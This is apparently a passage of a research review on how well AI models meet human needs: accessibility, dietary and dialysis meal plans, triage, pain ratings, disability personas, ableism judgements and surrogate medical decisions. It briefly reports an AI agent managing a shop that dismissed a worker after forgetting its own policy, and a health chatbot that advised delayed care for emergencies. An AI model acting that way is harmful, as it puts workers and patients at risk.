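| | No skill | General skill | Contrast skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements with too little contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
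| Runs that included an accessibility check | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Websites free of detected violations | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Tests of the website's features passed | 97% | 78% | 94% |

The last row is worrying because, with the general skill, the meal planners passed only 63% of their feature tests, down from 93%. A perfectly labelled recipe form doesn't help a blind cook if it doesn't save the recipe. Agents vary from run to run, so the skill may not be the only cause, but the average drop of 19 points was statistically significant.

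Some repairs also helped one group of disabled people but made things harder for another. Agents using the general skill often gave buttons longer hidden names for screen readers, leaving out the words shown on the buttons. Agents without the skill made the same mistake. On one course website, a button displayed "EpochHistory, in context" but its hidden name was "Go to course catalog". A blind visitor may well prefer the hidden name, but someone who controls the computer by voice because they can't use their hands will read out the displayed words, and the computer may not find a match.

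Three blind testers tried one website of each type, in versions with and without the general skill. They reported 38 problems in total without the skill and 32 with it. All the websites without the skill came from the best-scoring quarter of their type, so worse ones might have gained more.

The automated counts poorly predicted how many problems the testers reported. The meal planner had 15 faulty elements, and the testers reported ten, seven and five problems with it. The travel journal had 25 faulty elements, but no tester reported more than three problems. One likely reason is that checkers mostly find low contrast, which accounted for 83% of the violations in AIMAC's tests and makes no difference to someone who can't see the screen. A benchmark score can therefore improve a lot without any change that a blind visitor would notice.

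Evaluations seldom include disabled people. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published up to November 2025. Its table of participants lists disabled people in only nine studies. Of these 135 people, 132 were blind or had low vision, and three were deaf or hard of hearing. Twelve studies reported no participants of any kind. Few studies dealt with the needs of people with cognitive or learning disabilities, so researchers seem to prioritize vision, as the models do.

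Without disabled judges, a convincing explanation can be mistaken for a correct one. Koyama, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Interpretation Gap in Accessibility Testing*, had GPT-4o turn technical fault reports into stories about disabled users. Twelve students, most of whom knew nothing about software accessibility, found the stories more urgent and persuasive than the raw reports. In the paper's example story, a man with cerebral palsy struggles to press a "Follow" button because his taps land up to about 40 pixels off target. But according to the coordinates in the fault report, the button is 112 pixels high. If he aimed for the middle, he could tap up to 56 pixels too high or low and still hit it, so by these figures he would not miss.

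### Descriptions for people who can't check them

Many blind people already find AI useful. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 106 visually impaired people, 87% of whom said they used AI for visual help or would consider it. They valued it for identifying products while shopping or cooking, choosing clothes, reading facial expressions and understanding diagrams in chemistry and mathematics. The figure combines people who use such tools with people who only might, and the researchers recruited everyone online, which favours people who are comfortable with technology. Even so, these are ordinary tasks for which a blind person would otherwise often need a sighted helper, whose time and patience are limited.

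The respondents' main complaint was inaccuracy. They described wrong directions, misread signs and shadows mistaken for obstacles, and some said that the AI often failed to recognise hazards. Many struggled to verify what it told them. A blind cook can open a tin to check whether it contains tomatoes, but a blind pedestrian has no similarly easy and safe way to check whether the road is clear.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also tested 12 vision-language models, all now old, on pictures and videos, many of them recorded by blind people. Some of the wrong answers suggest that the models respond as if the user can see. Asked "Where are my keys?", a model replied "on mat". That is enough for a sighted person, but someone searching by touch needs to know that the keys were in the corner of the doormat, next to a slipper. Another model mistook a liquid level indicator, which tells a blind person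 when a cup is nearly full, for a measuring cup. This error seems to come from a lack of knowledge, probably because such devices seldom appear in the photographs that models learn from.

The models served blind people who don't speak English even less well. The model that scored highest on English questions about photographs, at 76%, scored only 17% when the researchers translated the questions into 34 other languages. No model scored above 45% on the translated questions.

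In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) asked six blind or low-vision people to rate AI descriptions of street scenes. The descriptions made the participants less afraid and suggested actions they could take. But the participants wanted a short overview followed by details, with directions and with distances in metres or steps. They disliked generic warnings to watch out for cars or pedestrians, which GPT-4o mini often added. Such warnings don't tell a blind person where the danger is, and a blind person can't look around to find it as a sighted person could.

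Once the model had a template based on these comments, participants strongly preferred its new descriptions. This suggests that the model already had most of the necessary information but had been presenting it for the wrong reader. Participants also preferred versions that a person had corrected, without knowing which those were. They disagreed about how much detail to include, so no single template will suit everyone.

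The participants judged the descriptions without relying on them to walk down a street. Feeling less afraid is a benefit only if the description is right. To test accuracy on a larger scale, Kim and colleagues had 25 sighted people compare about 2,000 descriptions with the photographs. This division of labour was sensible because sighted people can see whether a parked car is really on the left. The researchers accepted that sighted people couldn't judge how a description would make a blind person feel, so they replaced the question about fear with ones about hazards and invented details.

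### Judging a route from a photograph

Wheelchair users planning a trip often have to find out in advance whether they can get there, and a model that reads street photographs could check thousands of places. *Do VLMs See What Sensors Feel?* (2026) compared vision-language models' accessibility ratings of 407 places on the University of Florida campus with GPS records of how long wheelchair users lingered there. If the ratings are accurate, people should linger longer at places with lower ratings. For the strongest model, the correlation between rating and time was −0.40, and it strengthened to −0.54 when the researchers added guidance based on American disability law and criteria from experts.

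Expert guidance helped considerably, as it did with web pages. Squaring these correlations shows that the ratings accounted for 29% of the variation in lingering when the model had guidance, up from 16% when it had none. Most of the variation remained unexplained, but some of it has nothing to do with barriers, since people in wheelchairs also stop to talk to friends.

The ratings reflected visible features such as dropped kerbs and crossings. They were less reliable for slightly uneven surfaces, temporary obstructions and barriers that weren't visible from the camera's position. The problem here is that the photograph doesn't contain the information, not that the model lacks general knowledge or a reminder. For example, a bin that blocks the pavement this morning won't be in a picture from last year. The researchers recommend the method for preliminary screening and for deciding which places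 to inspect, which seems right.

A single rating also can't serve everyone who uses a wheelchair. One person can get over a low step that stops another, and someone who walks with a stick may care more about somewhere to sit. *Accessibility Scout* (2025) presents a system that learns one person's needs before it looks for problems in photographs. Ten people with different levels of mobility each spent about an hour with it, correcting and adding to its comments on pictures so it could describe what they could manage. It then applied those descriptions to 500 images of buildings and other places.

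Unlike a persona prompt written by a designer, the description here comes from the person who has the need, and that person can correct the model when it misunderstands. This works only for people who know what they can manage, and a new wheelchair user may not know yet. A photograph of a café also doesn't show how heavy the door is, so a careful visitor would still phone first.

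## How well do AI models judge hunger, fatigue, pain and other biological limits?

Hunger, thirst, tiredness, pain, cold and the need for a toilet vary with the hour and the person, whereas a step outside a café stays the same, so one good photograph can warn every wheelchair user who plans to go there. Bodily needs are also so familiar that people seldom mention them. Someone who asks an AI model to plan a day of sightseeing rarely adds that she will want to eat.

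A model can overlook a need that nobody stated, or it can misjudge how much a particular person needs or when. Researchers have mostly tested for the second failure.

### Meal plans that come up short

Dobrowolski (2026), in *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, asked free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for 35 days of meals for a healthy young adult. The meals had to be cheap and sustainable, meet Polish nutritional standards, and provide 2,000, 2,500 or 3,000 kilocalories (kcal) a day. Dobrowolski analysed each day's menu with professional dietary software and found that every plan provided less energy, on average, than its target.

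| Daily target | ChatGPT's shortfall | Gemini's shortfall | Copilot's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 kcal | 289 kcal | 460 kcal | 301 kcal |
| 2,500 kcal | 348 kcal | 535 kcal | 284 kcal |
| 3,000 kcal | 478 kcal | 371 kcal | 546 kcal |

Only about a quarter of the 315 daily menus added up to within 10% of the target, even though the request stated the target, so the models didn't have to notice that the user would be hungry.

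Dobrowolski suspects most of the missing energy was fat. Fat supplied a smaller share of the plans' energy than Polish standards recommend, and some plans left out cooking fat. A tablespoon of oil contains about 120 kcal, so two or three unlisted tablespoons would close the smallest of these gaps. The weekly budget of 110 złoty may also have kept portions small.

A healthy person who is 300 kcal short will probably get hungry and eat more, which would partly correct the mistake. But she would not feel other shortfalls, such as a lack of vitamin D. None of the menus met the standard for vitamin D, though this is a harsh test, because people get most of their vitamin D from sunlight and Poland recommends supplements.

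The danger is greater for people on dialysis, who usually have to limit potassium and phosphorus because their kidneys no longer remove enough of them. Too much potassium can stop the heart with little warning. *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama on descriptions of 50 patients, comparing the nutrient content each model listed for its meal plans with values from government databases. Depending on the model, 12 to 42% of plans had a listed calorie count within 10% of the database value, and 8 to 40% had a listed potassium content that close. All four models understated potassium and phosphorus, so a patient who relied on their figures could eat too much of both.

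*Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* found that AI plans for teenagers provided lower nutrient intake than dietitians' plans. *Large Language Models as Clinical Nutrition Decision Tools* compared several models' diets for type 2 diabetes with one dietitian's. The diets from ChatGPT-5 Auto and two versions of Gemini 2.5 provided significantly less energy than the dietitian's, and those from every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided significantly less carbohydrate. But one dietitian's diet can't show how often dietitians make mistakes. The study of teenagers also cites a review in which most earlier studies rated ChatGPT's meal planning satisfactory, and some rated it at least as good as dietitians'.

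Most of these errors come from failing to properly check the result, which is the last step in accounting for a need. A model with access to a food database can add up the nutrients in a menu with a short program, just as a coding agent can calculate whether its text is too pale. The chatbots Dobrowolski tested either didn't add up their menus or did it badly.

### How much exercise, and how warm a room?

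Exercise plans require a judgement about fatigue. *Is generative artificial intelligence catalyzing a paradigmatic transformation in sport science?* reviews eight evaluations of AI advice on rehabilitation, for example after knee surgery. Given detailed, structured prompts, older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini mostly followed clinical guidelines with moderate to high accuracy. Their recurring weaknesses included deciding how much exercise to prescribe and how to increase it over time.

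Guidelines help least on these points. They can recommend a range of repetitions, but the right number on a given day depends on how the patient slept and how her knee felt after the last session. A physiotherapist can see her leg start to shake on the eighth repetition and stop her there, even though he, like a model, doesn't feel her fatigue. A model that writes the plan in advance would have to ask her to report back.

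People also differ in what temperature they find comfortable, and the usual way to predict this is to ask them repeatedly whether they would like to be warmer or cooler. Conventional machine-learning systems need about 60 answers from each occupant of a building before their predictions become stable, according to research described in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026). Quintana and colleagues had hoped to need far fewer by using answers from similar occupants. The replication found no evidence that this improves predictions.

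Some researchers now use language models as "digital occupants" in simulated buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of AI for heating and cooling, concludes that these simulations depend on uncalibrated assumptions about what real people prefer. There seems to be no sound test of a language model's predictions against occupants' own ratings. If the recorded answers of similar people are little help in predicting an occupant's ratings, a persona prompt that gives the occupant's age and sex probably won't help much more.

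### Pain that someone else has to rate

Pain is a good subject for comparing models with people because clinicians' ratings of patients' pain have often been compared with the patients' own. In *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, emergency physicians gave a lower score than the patient in 70.1% of 77 cases and a higher score in 16.9%. Patients rated their pain as severe almost twice as often as the physicians did (48.1% against 26.0%). In *Agreement of pain assessment between nurses and patients in the Emergency Department*, nurses' scores averaged 6.77 out of 10, while their 100 patients' scores averaged 8.24.

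The gap between a patient's pain and an observer's estimate of it can be widest where it does the most harm. In *Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients*, intensive-care nurses came within one point of the patient's score 73% of the time. But 33% of patients gave a score of four or more, compared with 18% of nurses, so the nurses tended to miss the pain that patients found unacceptable.

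In *Inability of Physicians and Nurses to Predict Patient Satisfaction*, clinicians underestimated pain at discharge in roughly half of the patients who had any. The overall rate was only 20%, but about 62% of patients reported no pain, which can't be underestimated, so every underestimate came from the remaining 38%. All these clinicians had felt pain themselves, but people judge a bodily state poorly when they aren't in it.

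A language model could avoid this error by accepting the patient's own pain score, but babies and people with advanced dementia can't give one. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models short descriptions of patients with conditions such as kidney stones or a broken leg. Their main tests left out the patient's score, so the models had to judge pain from behaviour such as pacing or lying still in a dark room.

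Research has found that American clinicians treat the pain of Black and Hispanic patients less than that of white patients. In two experiments, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, changing only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or implied through the name. The models' severity ratings differed between groups by less than one point out of ten. Young and Matthews also detected no bias in the models' decisions about strong painkillers, though the first experiment was too imprecise to rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

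The models disagreed much more with one another. They chose the higher opioid dose for the same white male patient in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. A patient's pain relief could therefore depend heavily on which model a hospital had bought. Some of the spread may come from differences in software and prompt format. The patients were also invented, so there was no actual level of pain to compare the answers with.

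*Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models* (Amidei, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on Spanish-language accounts of life with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread chronic pain. Forty-three patients wrote the accounts, and GPT-4 scored each one for severity and disability from 0 to 10. Its severity scores typically differed from those of two human experts by about 1.2 points and tended to be slightly higher. Clinicians often underestimate pain, so the higher scores might be closer to the truth, but the comparison with experts can't show whether they are.

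Comparing GPT-4's scores with the patients' own questionnaires is more useful. The two correlated at 0.43 to 0.49, so GPT-4's scores accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in the patients' scores. The questionnaire asked how the condition had affected people in the past week, whereas the written accounts covered years, so even a perfect reader of the accounts would have scored well below a correlation of 1. A fairer test would have a nurse, a model and the patient rate the same pain at the same moment, which none of these studies did.

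### How soon do symptoms need care?

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it does triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, using 60 written cases. Varying details such as the patient's race and what friends had said produced 960 answers. In each, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

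That result rests on only four descriptions of two conditions. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In a separate test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers.

Its explanations in the asthma case suggest that it detected the danger but gave it too little weight. It identified a raised level of carbon dioxide as an early sign that the man wasn't breathing well enough, but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In borderline cases, it was also more likely to change its recommendation when friends or family had played down the symptoms (13.3% of answers, compared with 3.3% when they hadn't).

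Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the triage error rate comes from the test itself. They gave the same cases to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the wording and the answer format.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies scored as not urgent enough |
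|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four levels | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four levels | 21% |

The 50% figure overstates how badly the models did. The free-text answers that counted as errors told the patient to get care the same day, and many added when to go straight to the emergency department, for example if a blood sugar reading was high. The scoring had no level for this advice, so these answers counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed 23 of the models' answers, including some on other cases, considered 20 of them safe. The physician also disagreed with the original researchers' view that the asthma patient clearly had to go to the emergency department.

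Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't rule out problems with it. But they show that a single-message test can't measure an important part of triage. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% of the answers asked a direct question. In a real conversation the patient could reply, but the test scored the question as if it were the final advice.

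Studies have found missed emergencies in more than one product. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, a general-purpose model given symptom descriptions in Japanese repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action despite clear warning signs. Settings that made its answers more consistent did not solve the problem. These studies used doctors' judgements as the standard and did not report how doctors or nurses would score on the same test, so they can't show whether a telephone nurse would do better.

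### A day out with no lunch in it

In all these tests, the prompt raised the subject of food, pain or illness. Planning a day is a better test of whether a model accounts for bodily needs unprompted. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It had 15 AI agents plan trips for various kinds of traveller, such as an elderly person or a family with children, without telling the agents what those travellers needed. A program then checked whether the hotels, attractions and cars had suitable facilities. The best agent, which used GPT-5.6, failed this check on 53.7% of the tasks where it applied. It failed no other requirement on more than 13.3% of tasks.

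The test covers wants as well as needs, because some of its travellers love luxury. It scores facilities, but not whether travellers have time to eat. Other planning tests include rest, but in ways that make them less informative here. *PlanningBench* (2026) lists rest time and limits on drivers' hours among its explicit constraints, which tests whether a model follows instructions. *Wide-Horizon Thinking and Simulation-Based Evaluation for Real-World LLM Planning with Multifaceted Constraints* (2025) sends a simulated traveller through each plan and tracks the traveller's stamina. But a language model, which never gets tired, plays the traveller and estimates the stamina.

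Suppose a woman tells a model that she and her father have one day in a city. They arrive by train at 9:30 and leave at 19:00, and they want to see the castle, the museum, the botanic garden and the view from the hill. The model could plan a day in which all four sights are open and all the buses run, but leave no time for lunch, which a competent answer would include.

| Need | What the plan can include without asking | What the model has to ask |
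|---|---|---|
| Food and drink | Lunch at a usual hour and a stop for a drink in the afternoon | Are there foods they can't eat, or times when they must eat? |
| Toilets | Where they are, and a warning before the longest stretch without one | Does either of them need one often, or need an accessible one? |
| Rest | Places to sit, and some slack before the train | How far can they walk, and can they manage hills and stairs? |
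| Medication | Nothing that is safe to assume | Does any medicine have a set time, go with food or need to stay cold? |

Asking about each of these separately would annoy most people, but a single question could cover nearly all of them: "Does either of you need to eat, rest or take medicine at particular times, or have trouble with hills, stairs or finding a toilet?" The father can answer it without naming an illness. The model can send a draft plan with the question and state its assumptions, so that two healthy people can set off without replying. A brief mention of toilets in the plan is enough, such as "Lunch in the museum café, with toilets on the same floor."

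A travel plan can include lunch and still fail to meet a traveler's needs. If a father has to eat by one o'clock and the plan puts lunch at half past two, the model has included his need but got the timing wrong. If the only castle tour clashes with his lunch and the model keeps the tour, it has given the need too little weight. If the café is closed that day, the model has failed to check its opening hours. A good plan would also name the sight to drop if he gets tired, since nobody can know in the morning how he will feel by late afternoon.

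### When software sets the shift

Unlike a tourist with a bad plan, a warehouse worker whose pace is set by software may lose pay or her job if she ignores the software and goes to lunch. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite a survey in which 42% of employers in the European Union already used AI for staffing decisions, although nearly half distrusted it for that purpose. They warn that such a system can comply with data-protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules and too much pressure.

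Scheduling software can leave out breaks even when it has information about human needs. Suppose a program plans shifts to maximise parcels packed per hour. Unless someone makes breaks a requirement, the program treats a break only as lost parcels, so its best schedule has none. Adding a minimum break is easy, as the constraints in PlanningBench show. Since 2022, California has forbidden warehouse quotas that leave workers no time for meals, rest or the toilet, so an employer there can't leave breaks up to the program.

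An employer who forgot about breaks will presumably add them when workers complain, while one who reads the complaints and keeps the parcel target has decided that parcels matter more than breaks. Their schedules would look identical, so an investigator would have to examine what each employer knew and did. Blaming the AI for not understanding hunger would understate the second employer's responsibility.

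An AI agent that manages people can also forget a rule. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, describes a San Francisco shop where Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, managed employees. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. This case concerned lateness, but an agent could also forget a rule about meal breaks.

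Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining to cover the design of such systems as well as their introduction. They cite an OECD experiment at three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. Three firms is a small sample, but workers can tell an employer things that a parcel count leaves out, such as how long it takes to walk to the toilet and back.

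## How well do AI models understand what people need from one another?

A design can do its mechanical job without meeting social needs such as respect, belonging, privacy, independence and a say over one's own life. For example, a schedule can give warehouse workers enough time to go to the toilet but still humiliate them by showing each visit on a screen their colleagues can see.

Designers use a tool called Persona-L to create an imaginary person with Down syndrome and chat with it. The age menu stopped at 40 because the developers' data covered people aged 10 to 40. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, caregivers who tried the tool objected that the menu implied that people with Down syndrome die young, when many now live well beyond 40. Testing whether the menu worked would not have revealed the insult, because every option did work.

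### Personas that are always happy

Persona-L's language model looks up passages in public accounts of life with Down syndrome and writes its replies in character. To evaluate it, ten family caregivers and specialists each created three personas, set in family life, education and employment, and talked with one.

The participants thought most of the facts were right. They recognised the visual schedules and checklists that the personas described, and one said that her stepbrother, like her persona, enjoyed helping in the kitchen. But he would never say so, whereas the personas said everything at length and with polish. They typically gave an answer, then a reason, then a question, and they were relentlessly cheerful. Participants pointed out that people with Down syndrome have bad days too, and that a persona without any seems to have no inner life.

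Looking up real accounts did little to remove stereotypes. A program that estimates how likely each sentence is to be a stereotype gave an average of 33.6% for 864 of Persona-L's replies and 34.9% for GPT-4o's replies to the same questions. The program flagged some neutral sentences, so this small difference is hard to interpret.

None of the ten judges had Down syndrome, and caregivers can have stereotypes of their own. One caregiver thought only a "very high functioning" person could be a waiter. She may have been realistic about the people she knew, or she may have expected too little, as outsiders often do when they judge disabled people's lives.

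For *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) told GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral, all now old models, to imagine being a person with a disability and write a social media post. Some prompts named blindness, deafness, autism, cerebral palsy or depression. The researchers compared the models' 1,080 posts with about 1,250 by disabled people on Reddit.

A program that scores the emotional tone of words rated 96.4 to 99.7% of the models' posts as positive, depending on the model, and 53.1% of the real posts as negative. Another program found signs of depression in 47% of the real posts but in none of GPT-4o mini's, even when the prompt described the writer as depressed. Words such as "grateful", "proud" and "journey" were typical of the models' posts, while disabled people wrote more often about pain, doctors, jobs and money.

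Reddit posts are not a fair sample of disabled people's lives, since people often post there when something has gone wrong, and 204 of the posts came from a forum about depression. But even if all 204 were negative, about 44% of the other posts were negative too. The models were also told to introduce themselves, which encourages a cheerful tone, and the posts they wrote as people with no stated disability were almost all positive. The cheerfulness may therefore be mostly a general tendency of these models.

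The subjects the models chose are better evidence of a stereotype about disability. The models wrote more about inclusion, strength and struggle when the prompt mentioned a disability, and more about careers, festivals and dinner when it didn't. A designer who relied on such posts might build a support forum for disabled users but overlook that they also want to book restaurant tables.

A flattering portrayal of disabled people can also mislead a designer. She might ask an AI persona of a disabled customer about spending three hours on the telephone because a booking form didn't work. If the answer expresses gratitude for the agent's kindness and pride in being patient, she may conclude that the form is a minor nuisance. A real customer might tell her that he lost a day's pay. An insulting stereotype would be easier to notice, whereas a well-meaning designer has little reason to question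 a persona that makes disabled people look admirable.

### Which remarks are insulting?

Compliments can also be offensive. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 comments, mostly from social media, and classed 175 of them as ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. They had 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models rate the comments from 1 to 10, separately for ableism and for toxicity, which is how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion.

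| Who rated the 175 ableist comments | Average toxicity | Average ableism |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 |

The models' toxicity ratings did not differ significantly from disabled people's when a comment was openly hateful. When a comment sounded kind or curious, every model except Llama rated it as less toxic than disabled people did. Disabled people gave an average of 9.67 to a comment telling an autistic person to consider autism a gift because it "makes you smart", while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. They gave 8.40 to a compliment on a blind person's fashion sense, while Gemini gave it 2.60. The compliment is insulting because it assumes that blind people dress badly.

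Models also made the opposite mistake and overestimated ableism. One comment explained that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated the comment 1.33 for ableism, but Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0, perhaps because it contained the slur. A moderation system that relied on those ratings might delete this comment and leave the compliment up.

Another 40 disabled people judged the models' explanations of why comments were ableist, and often found them vague, clinical or judgemental. Disabled people's own explanations were more specific. In response to a commenter's question about how wheelchair users urinate, one person asked whether the commenter would like to share such intimate details, which makes the need for privacy obvious to anyone who has a body.

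Ratings from newer American models rose above those from disabled people. For *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), Phutane and Vashistha had 130 disabled people in the United States, 45 in India, and four American and four Indian models rate 100 of the comments. The American models now gave the ableist comments an average of 8.56 for ableism, compared with 6.47 from disabled Americans and 6.97 from disabled Indians. Gemini had gone from giving the lowest ratings of the four to the highest. The comments and the scale were slightly different, but not enough to explain such a large change.

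Disabled people in the United States and India also disagreed about how ableist the comments were. Americans rated "It's amazing how positive you are!" 5.28 for ableism on average, and many found such remarks controlling or ignorant. Indians rated it 1.63 and tended to see encouragement. Across all the comments, the two groups' ableism ratings correlated at only 0.55. One set of ratings can't match both groups, so a system needs information about the people it is protecting. Telling the models that the setting was India barely changed most of their ratings.

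Indian participants rated the comments about the same in English and Hindi, but the American models rated them as less toxic in Hindi. They gave "What is wrong with you?" a toxicity score of 8.32 in English and 3.17 in Hindi. Hindi also has casual and formal words for "you". When someone asked in casual Hindi why a person didn't get better glasses, participants imagined a concerned friend, while the formal version sounded to them like a stranger interfering. Several models instead rated casual comments as more harmful than formal ones, as if informality were always rude.

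### Choosing for a patient who cannot speak

When a patient is unconscious and cannot object to a treatment, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. Most people have left no written instructions, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*.

In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how well relatives and other representatives predict patients' treatment choices. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation or a breathing machine in imagined situations, for example after a stroke that left them in a coma. Their representatives separately predicted the answers. The representatives were right in about 68% of 19,526 pairs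 of answers. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) treats this figure as roughly the most one can expect even from close relatives.

One reason may be that relatives consult their own values. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a study in which representatives' own values and assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence their recommendations.

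Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that a statistical model could help predict a patient's wishes. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their wishes, then predict the patient's from the answers of people similar in age, religion, education and other traits. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working version. Using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, the model predicted with up to 70.6% accuracy whether someone would want resuscitation, and it was more accurate than the participants' partners.

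An accuracy of 70% may be only a small improvement over always guessing the most common answer. If 65% of people want resuscitation, always predicting yes is right 65% of the time, without any information about the patient. The Swiss model also predicted only one decision, and nobody in the survey was incapacitated when they answered.

Language models have done about as well under favourable conditions. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 a patient's answers to 28 questions about cancer treatment and asked it to predict 20 more. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on daily life and cost. GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time, but only 53% of the time when given five answers, barely better than chance. The 50 patients were artificial, generated from real patients' answers.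 Few people who arrive at a hospital unconscious have filled in such a questionnaire.

When people have already given some answers, a language model may not be the right tool for predicting others. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, and models then predicted their further decisions. Giving the language models 20 of a person's choices hardly improved their predictions. A small conventional program trained on the same 20 choices predicted the rest with 82% accuracy when people had to pick one patient, so the choices contained plenty of information that the language models did not use.

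Newer models do respond when a patient's values are stated outright. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that models recommended more aggressive treatment for patients who put a long life first or accepted risk, and less aggressive treatment for those who avoided risk or preferred natural remedies. For patients who put quality of life first, the change was in the expected direction but did not meet the paper's corrected threshold for significance. The models' baseline recommendations also differed. In a case of chest discomfort, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.0 for aggressiveness and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 2.0. These results come from only two cases, but the models that judged pain relief differed similarly.

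*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a language model to predict a patient's treatment preferences from material such as their messages, posts and medical records. Its main argument is that relatives often guess these preferences wrongly and suffer for having to guess. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that these decisions often have no medically correct answer, so doctors can't spare the family by choosing the best treatment themselves. The case for prediction seems strongest for patients who have no family. A prediction that is right 70% of the time may add little to a devoted daughter's judgement, but it could help a doctor who has never spoken to the patient and has nobody to call.

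*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* replies that if a patient's messages show what he wanted, his doctors and family can read them and don't need a prediction. If they don't, the model has nothing personal to base its prediction on. This is a good objection to a system that only answers "resuscitate" or "do not resuscitate", but a weaker one to a system that searches ten years of messages and shows the family what he wrote about his own father's death, so that they can judge what he meant.

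Another objection, raised in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, is that medical records often leave out what marginalised patients want. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of mistrust with historical causes. A model trained on those orders can't distinguish a patient who wants every treatment from one who fears that doctors will give up on him too soon.

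Wishes also change. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. Healthy people tend to underestimate how far they would adapt to a disability, so a model could predict perfectly what a man said at 50 and still choose wrongly for him at 70. Relatives face the same difficulty, although a daughter who visits every week may have noticed that he now enjoys a life he once said he couldn't bear. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* overstates the problem when it calls human representatives no better than chance, because they are right 68% of the time, and guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time.

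Even a very accurate prediction could cause trouble. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that families and doctors might feel morally or legally obliged to follow it, even when they believed something else was better for the patient. Some ethicists also object that respecting a person means basing the decision on that person's own reasons, and that a program could get the answer right without having any of them. Many patients would presumably settle for the right answer, but a family given only a percentage has no reasons to question or discuss.

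People who have made medical decisions for someone else seem to want help without giving up control. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 of them, 21 of whom supported using a tool that predicts what a patient would want. But they wanted to decide for themselves how to use it, and they worried that hospitals might use one to deny expensive care. The other five said they would not use it because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on a guess about the patient's wishes.

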